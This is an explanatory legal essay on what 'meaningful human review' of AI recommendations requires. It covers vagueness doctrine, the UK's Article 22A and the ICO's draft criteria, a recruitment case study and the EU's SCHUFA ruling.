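# "Meaningful" review of AI recommendations as a legal test

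## What a meaningful review test asks, and what vagueness means in law

Meaningful review is a legal requirement that a person exercise real judgment over a recommendation from an AI system or other algorithm before it takes effect. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several American states have written versions of it into data protection, consumer and insurance law. The recommendation may be a score, a flag, a ranking, a diagnosis or a draft decision, and the person whose job is to assess it is the reviewer. A reviewer who approves recommendations without assessing them is rubber-stamping. Few legislatures have defined what lies between rubber-stamping and real judgment.

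Suppose a hospital doctor must approve 100 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, each about whether a patient's chest scan needs follow-up. She would have just under five minutes for each if she did nothing else, or 72 seconds if she could spare only two hours between patients. At the end of the shift, the log shows 100 approvals. Whether she reviewed the recommendations depends on the test, and the same shift could pass one test and fail another. One test requires only that she opened every file. A stricter test requires that she looked at the scans themselves as well as the software's summary. An even stricter one requires that she formed her own view and would have refused a recommendation she thought wrong. A court could instead ignore her method and judge the results, in which case she would fail if, for example, four of the 100 recommendations were wrong and she approved all four.

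### Three legal uses of the test

What counts as meaningful review depends largely on why a court is asking. The law uses the concept for three purposes: to decide whether a decision counts as automated, to define what a duty requires, and to help allocate liability after someone is harmed.

The test is used to classify decisions mainly in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against solely automated decisions, meaning decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. Those special protections don't apply if the doctor's approvals are meaningful, because the decisions are then hers. Otherwise, the hospital has been taking automated decisions and owes its patients, among other things, a chance to contest them. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the same dividing line, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) criticises the Act for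 leaving "meaningful" vague. An organisation that wants to stay outside such a law has good reason to argue for a low bar. In its *Colorado ADMT Comments*, on that state's law on automated decision-making technology, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for confirmation that the law's obligations don't apply to a business if a person exercises independent judgment, even if that person frequently agrees with the software. On the Chamber's view, what matters is whether the reviewer can override a recommendation, regardless of how often she does.

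A duty to review applies even when the original decision was correct. If software materially influenced a decision against someone, such as one about a job, a loan or health care, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets that person request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. A business that owed such a review would breach the duty by giving a sham one.

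Liability comes up only after harm. If a patient sues because the software missed a tumour, the court has to decide whether the doctor met the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician. The patient must normally also prove that the doctor's failure caused the harm. If the doctor approved the scan without looking at it, but the tumour was too faint for any competent colleague to have seen, the doctor may well escape liability. The hospital could still have broken a duty to review and taken a solely automated decision.

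A separate distinction is whether the reviewer is a required step in a decision or oversees a system that decides. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the first a gate and the second a switch. A doctor is a gate if the software acts only once she approves. She is a switch if it acts unless she steps in within a set time to stop or change the process. A mandatory sign-off, even a routine one, always makes the signer a gate, so a doctor who clicks "approve" 100 times is causally necessary to 100 decisions but may have contributed nothing beyond the click to any of them. The GDPR's wording turns on whether a decision rests "solely" on automated processing, and Baum and Laux read it as naturally requiring a gate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and they read this as requiring a prepared person with real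 capacity to intervene. They conclude that a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

Anyone drafting a test therefore has an awkward choice. Proving that a person was there to review the AI's recommendation is easy, but it gives a court very little information. The purpose of the law is to ensure that the person's review was useful, and that requirement is vague.

### Vagueness, rules and standards

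A term is vague when it has borderline cases, in which someone who knows all the facts and speaks the language well still cannot tell whether the term applies. "Bald" is the usual example. "Meaningful review" is vague in the same way. If a doctor spent 40 seconds on a scan, looked mostly at the area the software had outlined, and agreed with the software, more facts about those 40 seconds might not settle whether she meaningfully reviewed the scan.

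Ambiguity is a different defect from vagueness. An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings, and a definition or the context can pick one. "Review" is ambiguous because it can mean a check before a decision takes effect or a reconsideration after somebody complains (Colorado's right is of the second kind). Generality is different again, and means only that a term covers a broad range of cases. A statute under which "a licensed physician" must sign every denial of cover is general, because it includes surgeons and psychiatrists alike, but it is hardly vague, because a register of licences settles nearly every case. Critics who call a review law vague sometimes mean that it is general, but even a very general law can make clear what people must do.

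H. L. A. Hart's 1958 essay *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* gives the standard account of how vague words work in law. Hart, a legal philosopher, considers a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. An ordinary car falls within the word's core of settled meaning. Roller skates and toy cars fall in what he called the penumbra, where the word alone does not decide the case and the judge has to choose. Meaningful review also has settled cases. A doctor who reads each scan before she sees the software's opinion, then compares the two, has reviewed the recommendations, while selecting all 100 and approving them with one click is not review. The 40-second case falls in the penumbra. A test can still be useful if some cases are hard, but its usefulness depends on how many real cases are hard, and with reviewers under time pressure that could be a great many.

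Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with the example of a working truck from the Second World War, which some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that nobody can say whether the truck counts as a vehicle without knowing what the ban is for. His argument also applies to review, because the law requires review for more than one purpose. A forty-second review might be enough to make the decision a human one under data protection law, but far too short to meet the standard of care for a suspected tumour.

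Lawmakers might consider replacing the standard with a rule. They fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance, but leave the content of a standard, such as reasonable care, to whoever applies it later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as one of cost. A rule costs more to make because lawmakers have to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use because the answer has to be worked out again each time a person tries to follow it, a lawyer advises on it or a court applies it. If F is the extra cost of writing the rule, c the extra cost of each use of the standard, and n the number of uses, the rule is cheaper when n × c is greater than F.

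Kaplow's argument for rules depends on decisions being both frequent and similar enough for one answer to fit them. AI review is frequent. A doctor with 100 recommendations a shift and 200 shifts a year makes 20,000 such decisions, and she cannot ring a lawyer in the 72 seconds she has for each. But the cases often differ too much for one answer to fit. A minimum of two minutes per recommendation would waste time on a plainly normal scan and be far too short for a thick hospital file. A reviewer could also satisfy it by leaving the file open while she did something else. And the software changes, so a minimum that suited one version may not suit the next.

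Kaplow also noted that a standard can become a rule. Once a court has ruled on a type of case and later courts follow it, the standard's content for that type is settled in advance. This requires decided cases, which review of AI recommendations has only begun to produce. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons why legislators draft broadly. Broad wording helps a bill pass, since each drafter can read a preferred meaning into it, and it leaves room to adapt as circumstances change. But it also causes difficulties later, in interpretation and enforcement.

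### When vagueness makes a law invalid

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, a US court may strike down a vague law on either of two grounds. The first is lack of fair notice, where a person of ordinary intelligence could not tell what the law forbids or requires. The second is arbitrary enforcement, where the law gives officials so little guidance that they can choose whom to enforce it against. British courts, by contrast, cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness.

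Vagueness is a weak argument against a civil standard. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties because the consequences of imprecision are less severe. It also said that economic regulation faces a looser test, because businesses can be expected to consult the law and can ask regulators what it means. Courts are stricter where a law touches speech or where a civil sanction is as grave as deportation. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a criminal sentencing law but said it did not doubt laws that apply a qualitative standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A meaningful review requirement is a standard of this kind.

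No court appears to have ruled on a vagueness challenge to a requirement of human review of AI. The nearest case is from Colorado, where xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in April 2026 to block the state's 2024 AI law, which carried penalties of $20,000 per violation. In one count of its complaint, xAI argues that the terms "algorithmic discrimination", "substantial factor" and "reasonable care" are vague, and it calls the last of these "undefined and uncertain". The count does not mention human review. That is unsurprising, because xAI sued as a developer of AI, and the businesses that use AI are the ones that must provide review.

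Colorado has since replaced that law with Senate Bill 26-189, which does define meaningful human review. The privacy group EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*), but the suit is still pending. Colorado's Department of Law adopted rules under the new act on November 19, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). xAI then had 28 days to seek an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint, and the state cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on any such motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A challenge to the new definition is therefore possible, but nobody had reported one by early December.

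A second xAI suit suggests how such a challenge might go. xAI challenged a California law on disclosure of training data, arguing among other things that the law's open-ended list of topics left companies unsure what it required. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that criteria are not vague merely because they are not exhaustive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and xAI has appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company's case at argument in November. If the reasoning holds, a review law with a non-exhaustive list of relevant factors should survive the same objection.

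A law can satisfy the vagueness doctrine and still be a bad test. The doctrine requires only a minimum of clarity, and a standard well above that minimum may still be too unclear for doctors to plan around or for judges to agree on.

### Whether anyone can tell that a review took place

The deeper objection to the test is that review happens in the reviewer's head. The log may show that the doctor opened a scan at 10:14 and approved the software's recommendation at 10:15. An expert who saw at once that the recommendation was right would leave the same two entries as an exhausted colleague who approved it without checking. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers systems that flag their own doubtful predictions for a human to check, and describes persistent agreement with flagged predictions as consistent with rubber-stamping. Such agreement is also consistent with a model that is usually right.

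The doctor's honest evidence may not settle the matter either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The biased reviewer looks at the scan, thinks about it and sincerely agrees with the machine, so neither error is rubber-stamping. Experiments have found the effect in experienced clinicians as well as novices. Baum and Laux describe a subtler version in a clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger. She draws on that sense even when she overrides the system. She could not say whether her judgment was independent, and it is hard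 to see what a cross-examiner could ask her to find out.

Hindsight then biases how people judge whatever evidence there is. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended badly, using versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An AI case adds another distortion. The doctor saw the wrong recommendation as number 63 of 100, but the court sees it without the other 99 and with the tumour already circled on the scan.

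Records can make a review look meaningful when it was not, so requiring reviewers to keep them is an incomplete remedy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that government agencies have an incentive to produce "defensive documentation" because they expect a court to read it. The Chamber of Commerce wants businesses to be able to prove meaningful involvement through documented processes, override capabilities and training programmes, but a company can have all of these while its reviewers approve everything unread. *Unequal Uncertainty* favours a stronger record, in which reviewers give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, but concedes that which forms of documentation improve decisions needs further study. A newer difficulty is that a language model can write a plausible reason for each of the 100 approvals in less time than the doctor needs to read one.

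Together, these objections pose a dilemma, because testing for outward signs of review encourages people to fake them, while testing whether the reviewer actually considered the recommendation leaves the court to guess when it already knows the outcome was bad.

Defenders of the test can answer that courts routinely face this problem. Negligence law requires "reasonable care", which is at least as vague as "meaningful review", and courts long ago stopped judging it by the defendant's state of mind. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a hayrick that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment, but the English court held him to the caution of a prudent man. A court could likewise judge review by what a competent doctor would have opened, compared and queried, rather than by whether the doctor truly thought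 about the scan. Where state of mind does matter, as in fraud, judges and juries infer it from conduct.

Courts can also rely on expert witnesses to explain what competent practice looks like. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that professionals judge each other's work, as when doctors judge doctors. Custom is another benchmark, though not always a conclusive one. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind reasonable prudence. This matters for AI review because rubber-stamping could become the custom. Precedent also clarifies the standard case by case.

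The reply works well for liability, where there is an injured patient, a single decision and time to examine it. It is weaker for the other two purposes. A regulator checking whether a hospital's decisions are solely automated has to judge thousands of approvals, most of them correct, with no injury to start from and no expert to go through each one. There is also little precedent on what "meaningful" review requires, whereas "reasonable care" works partly because courts have spent nearly two centuries deciding what it means for hayricks, tugboats and surgeons.

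American courts have already applied one such standard to people who relied on AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without reading any of them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He drew a distinction, useful for reviewers generally, between a careless inquiry, which may be merely unreasonable, and signing after no inquiry at all, which was bad faith. Courts have continued to punish the same failure. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to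 pay $2,500 over an AI-drafted brief that contained invented quotations.

The word "reasonable" caused little trouble in these cases because a citation either exists or does not. Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute and get the same answer before filing or years later, so hindsight does not distort the judgment. A false citation also nearly proves that the signer did not check it. The doctor's review of a scan is harder to judge, because a careful reader can miss a tumour and the truth may emerge only months later. A lawyer's review is also harder to judge when the cited case is real and the dispute is over whether it supports the argument, which is a matter of degree on which two careful readers can differ.

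## The United Kingdom's statutory test and its regulator's criteria

The test for human review in British data protection law is in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. Under this article, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament inserted the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to replace a provision inherited from EU law, and it has been in force since 5 February 2026. The Act does not define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tried to explain the word in draft guidance of 31 March 2026.

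### What depends on the label

Article 22A matters only for significant decisions, meaning those with a legal effect on someone or a similarly significant one. Refusing someone a benefit is significant and recommending a film usually isn't, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the part of the draft guidance that explains the test. (ADM is automated decision-making.)

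If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C gives the person affected four safeguards. The organisation must tell her about the decision, let her make representations, have a person review it if she asks, and let her contest it. If someone was meaningfully involved in the decision, Article 22C doesn't apply. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that the Act now gives a right to meaningful information about the system's logic only for decisions covered by Article 22C, so she doesn't have that right either.

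Britain used to ban solely automated decisions of this kind, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* calls the new approach "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it doesn't apply retroactively. A lender can now usually automate refusals lawfully if it provides the four safeguards.

Medical decisions face stricter rules because health data is specially protected. Under Article 22B, an organisation may not take a solely automated significant decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the decision is based entirely on data the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law. A lender whose staff approve refusals without reviewing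 them has failed to provide safeguards, but a hospital whose doctor approves 100 scan recommendations unread may have had no right to take those decisions that way at all. Fines under the UK GDPR can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Parliament could have used the same words for hospitals, employers and banks, but it chose "meaningful", which suggests that they need more than an option to override decisions that nobody uses. A court might give the contrast less weight, since the intelligence services have long had their own data protection rules.

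Article 22A also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates or predicts personal characteristics, such as someone's health or performance at work. A clinical risk score is profiling. The article doesn't specify how much weight profiling should carry, or whether it counts for or against meaningful human involvement. The ICO considers profiling often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result, and concludes that organisations should examine it critically. That makes sense for an opaque model but is less convincing for a score built from five familiar risk factors, which a doctor could check by hand.

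### Who can settle the meaning

Under Article 22D(1), a government minister can make regulations declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The minister could use this power to turn part of the standard into a rule, for example by declaring that a reviewer who sees only a score is never meaningfully involved. A minister who wanted to spare businesses the safeguards could also declare a quick sign-off sufficient. No minister appears to have used the power so far.

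The regulator's guidance is not final either. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May. Mondaq reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, later gave winter 2026 as the date. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, whereas ordinary guidance doesn't bind them. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described both the guidance work and the code as forthcoming.

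The ICO considered writing something closer to a rule. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), compares four options, the most ambitious of which would have described the stages of automation and specified which of them count as meaningful human involvement. The ICO rated this option green for strategic fit, public confidence, risk and impact, but red for deliverability. It chose a less detailed option as an interim solution until the code is ready. This is Kaplow's trade-off in practice, with the regulator declining to do the upfront work that a rule requires. However, its reasons were mostly about the other half of the option, a review of technical and organisational measures that smaller firms might find hard to adopt. The ICO gave no separate reason for not specifying which stages count.

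### The draft's five criteria

The ICO's draft lists five criteria for the person involved. She should review the decision when her review can affect the result, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. The list is not exhaustive, and she should apply it every time she makes a decision about a person.

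The draft's strictest criterion is timing. It mostly uses "should" for the criteria, but it uses "must" when requiring that a person be involved before the decision takes effect, while that person can still change it. In one of its examples, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits in real time, and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO counts those decisions as solely automated.

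The ICO has since extended the point to AI agents, which may take many small decisions that add up to a significant one. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, and that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions won't necessarily be meaningful.

Spot checks don't satisfy the test. If the hospital doctor with 100 recommendations carefully examined every twentieth and let the software decide the rest, 95 patients would receive solely automated decisions. The ICO's reasoning seems a sound reading of Article 22A, which concerns "the decision" about a particular person. But it means that a hospital's spot checks don't change how the unchecked decisions are classified, even though such checks may find more errors than a tired doctor who opens all 100 files.

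People who design or configure the system don't count as involved, because they finish their work long before anyone's case comes up. People who only enter the data don't count either. The draft exempts simple rules that a person sets in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, on the ground that the software is only applying a human decision. A recruiter who chooses how heavily a hiring tool should weigh adaptability or resourcefulness falls between these cases. The ICO treats the resulting scores as profiling, and says that helping to design or configure the model is not enough to count as involvement.

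The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved, but the draft doesn't specify what the record must contain. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO assumes, without showing, that the manager's review was a real one.

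Nearly the same criteria apply when a person affected by a solely automated decision asks for someone to review it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this review "human intervention", to distinguish it from "human involvement" before a decision. The reviewer must also consider any new evidence the person supplies, but does not have to understand the system's "logic". The organisation normally has a month to respond. An organisation that makes decisions without meaningful review must therefore still provide it afterwards to anyone who asks.

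### One hiring process, two legal results

In a case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on automated recruitment, the ICO applies the test to a hiring manager who uses a tool that marks each job applicant red, amber or green. The manager can see every applicant's score and answers, and has been trained to review them all. In practice, she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that these are solely automated decisions.

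The same manager, using the same tool, may therefore have made human decisions about the green candidates and automated ones about the red. The law applies to each decision separately, so an employer cannot certify its hiring process as a whole. It must provide the Article 22C safeguards to the red candidates but not to the green ones whose answers she weighed. Whether an amber candidate is entitled to them depends on whether she read that candidate's file, and unless she kept a record, nobody may be able to tell.

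An overall disagreement rate can hide this split. Suppose the tool marks 40 applicants green and 100 red, and the manager rejects ten of the green applicants after reading their answers but accepts every red score. She has disagreed with the tool in ten of 140 cases, or about 7%, which looks like some evidence of independent judgment, but her disagreement rate for applicants marked red is zero.

The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter whose review does count as meaningful. That recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, can also consult CVs, and weighs up the tool's ranking before deciding on each candidate. Most hiring managers presumably do something between these extremes, and the ICO doesn't say how much review is enough.

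The chapter also gives a general formula. Involvement is meaningful if a person can exercise real influence over the decision and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, but not if people apply the system's result "without meaningful consideration" of whether it was appropriate. The manager fits both descriptions, because she had every power she needed but didn't use it on the red candidates. The case study shows that in such a conflict the ICO looks at what the person did. But the formula then defines meaningful involvement by meaningful consideration, which is no clearer.

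Employers whose hiring process resembles the one in the case study can either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The first option may use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The ICO acknowledges that such tools exist to reduce human labour.

### What employers say about their own checking

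The case study grew out of the ICO's work with employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives the number of employers as 30, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* gives it as over 30. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO was not persuaded, because employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers.

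The ICO studied a small group of employers and concluded cautiously that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. Even though it was in direct contact with the employers, it had to infer what their managers were doing. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Unlike that 37%, most employers in the ICO's study did not think of themselves as automating decisions.

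The figures in the impact assessment are more reassuring, but they are self-reported. In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The hiring manager's employer could truthfully have said that it checks outputs, since she glanced at every red score. Much of the AI these organisations use also makes no decisions about people, so the figures don't measure compliance with Article 22A.

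The impact assessment also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% among large ones. The ICO attributes this to many organisations calling their systems "decision support" because people remain involved to some degree, and it infers that true automated decision-making is rare. But its recruitment report, published the same month, found employers using that label for decisions that were probably automated. If hiring is typical, the 1% figure is too low, perhaps by a lot.

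### Which criteria an organisation can prove

The five criteria require different kinds of evidence. Some concern the reviewer's powers, which an organisation sets out in writing, while others concern how she handles a particular case.

| Criterion | What documents can show | What needs evidence of conduct | What stays vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at a point where it can affect the result | When she approved the decision and when it took effect | Whether she assessed the case in between | How much assessment is enough |
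| Ability to influence the outcome | A working override function | Whether workload leaves her time to use it | How easy an override must be |
| Discretion and authority to change the decision | Job description and company policy | How managers treat staff who disagree with the system | Whether she may need a superior's approval |
| Training and qualifications | Certificates and course materials | Whether she recognises the system's typical errors | How much of a complex model's logic she must understand |
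| Taking account of the relevant data | Which files she opened and what reasons she wrote | Whether the data affected her view | Which data are relevant |

An organisation can prove the middle three criteria largely from its files, and in the recruitment case those files would have looked good. The manager's employer had trained her to review every score, shown her every answer and left the final click to her. She failed the first and last criteria, which depend on conduct and are also the vaguest. An employer that prepares for an inspection by collecting policies and certificates will have good evidence on the points least likely to be disputed.

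EPIC (2026) objected in June that the draft leaves a "massive loophole", because a person could press a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. The ICO has closed that loophole on paper, since it counted the hiring manager's rejections of the red candidates as automated even though she was, in effect, pressing such a button. EPIC's objection is stronger as a concern about proof. A rejected candidate doesn't know which colour the system gave her or how long the manager spent on her file, and if the employer believes that a human decided, it won't send her the notice that would prompt her to ask.

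### Warnings that satisfy the wording

An organisation might try to meet the test by changing what the reviewer sees. One such design is selective friction, the name that *Unequal Uncertainty* gives to putting a yellow flag on doubtful predictions. The article measures doubt by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it puts the chances at 50:50. If a lender sets the threshold at 0.8, an applicant with a 30% predicted risk of default is flagged, because the entropy is 0.88, but an applicant with a 10% risk is not, because the entropy is 0.47.

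This looks like meaningful involvement, because the loan officer sees the prediction, receives a warning when it is doubtful, and makes the final decision. If that is enough, the lender does not have to provide the Article 22C safeguards. But the officer may accept flagged and unflagged predictions alike, in which case the applicant has lost those safeguards even though the warning made no difference to the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that the Act gives firms an incentive to build such a process, because the mere presence of a human may be enough to exempt a decision from the safeguards.

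In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score when sentencing if it was not the sole basis for the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. *Unequal Uncertainty* expresses doubt that the warnings made judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and tend to anchor on a score once they have seen it.

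The ICO's draft addresses part of this argument, because its criteria concern what the person did and a flag is a feature of the software. The criteria also apply to every decision, so a loan officer who considers the flagged applications carefully but accepts the software's recommendations on the rest without review has made solely automated decisions about the unflagged applicants, like the manager with her red candidates. The flag might make this more likely if the officer starts to treat its absence as permission not to review an application.

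The criteria are less effective against a reviewer who engages with each case but judges it badly. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites evidence that most decision-makers who override an algorithm do no better than chance. Such a loan officer can influence outcomes, has authority and takes the data into account, so she would probably pass all five criteria unless someone questioned her training. Her decisions would then count as human under Article 22A, and applicants would lose their safeguards even though her involvement did not help them. They might still have a claim under the Equality Act if her overrides put a protected group at a disadvantage.

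### The hospital triage example

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives an example from emergency medicine in which a hospital's system analyses incoming patients' symptoms, medical history and demographic indicators, sorts the patients into urgency categories, and triages them accordingly. The ICO says the risk prediction is profiling, and that using it to triage patients without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making. The safeguards would apply because the draft lists access to medical treatment among the effects that can make a decision significant.

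The example has no reviewer, and it is harder to say what kind of review the hospital would have to add. A nurse's review should pass if she understands the system well enough and, when each patient arrives, sees the category, reads the symptoms behind it, speaks to the patient and then confirms or changes it. If she confirms the category from its colour alone, her review fails even with the same authority and training, because she hasn't considered the data.

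A busy department might instead tell its nurse to recheck only the patients marked urgent. As in the recruitment case, nobody would review the others, but here a patient wrongly marked as able to wait could die.

It is also unclear whether review comes in time if a senior nurse rechecks the whole queue every 15 minutes. She can still move any patient who is waiting, but the wait is itself an effect of the triage decision and began when the software assigned the category. On a strict reading of the draft, she is too late for everyone already in the queue. A hospital could avoid the problem by holding each category until a nurse approves it, but this would delay the patients who most need speed. It could not exempt urgent cases on the ground that the software had decided in the patient's favour, because Article 22A, unlike the Act's police version of the test, is not limited to adverse decisions.

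If the nurse's review is not meaningful, the hospital has fewer lawful options than an employer would, because it is using health data and must also meet one of Article 22B's conditions. Consent is poorly suited to an emergency department, where some patients arrive unconscious.

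## European rulings on token human review, and the Uber cases

Article 22 of the GDPR, which Britain has replaced, still applies in the EU. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects. The requirement that human review be meaningful comes from European regulators' guidelines rather than the article itself, and courts have had to work out what evidence satisfies it. In Amsterdam, two courts considered the same Uber review team and reached opposite conclusions, largely because the drivers disputed Uber's account in only one of the cases.

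### Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Article 22 works as a ban with exceptions, although it is worded as a right. An organisation may leave a significant decision to a machine if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or EU or national law allows it. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

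An organisation escapes these obligations if a person takes the decision, so it has a reason to involve one just for show. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection regulators, addressed this in guidelines revised in February 2018. They require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and rule out "fabricating human involvement" as a way round Article 22. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data. She must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) points out in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

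The guidelines don't bind courts. Gellert and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Article 22 arguably doesn't apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee merely rubber-stamps it. They asked for case law to clarify the boundary. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar case in 2023.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that uses statistics to predict whether people will repay loans and supplies the scores to banks. One applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined the method but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the banks decided who got a loan.

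The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling, sets out the three conditions the Court applied:

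- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score did, even though a bank employee received it and decided on the loan.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The score met this condition because a low one led the bank to refuse the loan in "almost all cases".

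The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have taken a decision. The bank could not provide it either, because it did not have that information.

"Draws strongly" is easier to measure than "meaningful", because a court can count how often a bank's decisions follow the score. But the Court set no threshold. "Almost all" covers a bank that refuses 97% of low scorers and probably doesn't cover one that refuses 60%. It is unclear whether it covers one that refuses 80%.

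A high refusal rate among low scorers may also mislead. If the score is accurate, a loan officer who reads every file carefully will refuse most of them too. Comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off would give better evidence. Suppose the bank's minimum score is 50 out of 100. Applicants who score 49 and 51 should have very similar finances. If the bank refuses 97% of those on 49 but only 15% of those on 51, the cut-off probably explains most of the difference. If it refuses 60% of those on 49 and 55% of those on 51, its staff are evidently looking at other things. Even this comparison wouldn't show what happened to a particular applicant, and only the bank has the figures.

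The SCHUFA test and the 2018 guidelines can also lead to different results. An officer with authority and competence who considers all the data but nearly always follows the score would satisfy the guidelines, but she might still be drawing strongly on the score. The Court didn't have to choose between them, because nobody had shown that the bank's staff did much more than follow SCHUFA's score.

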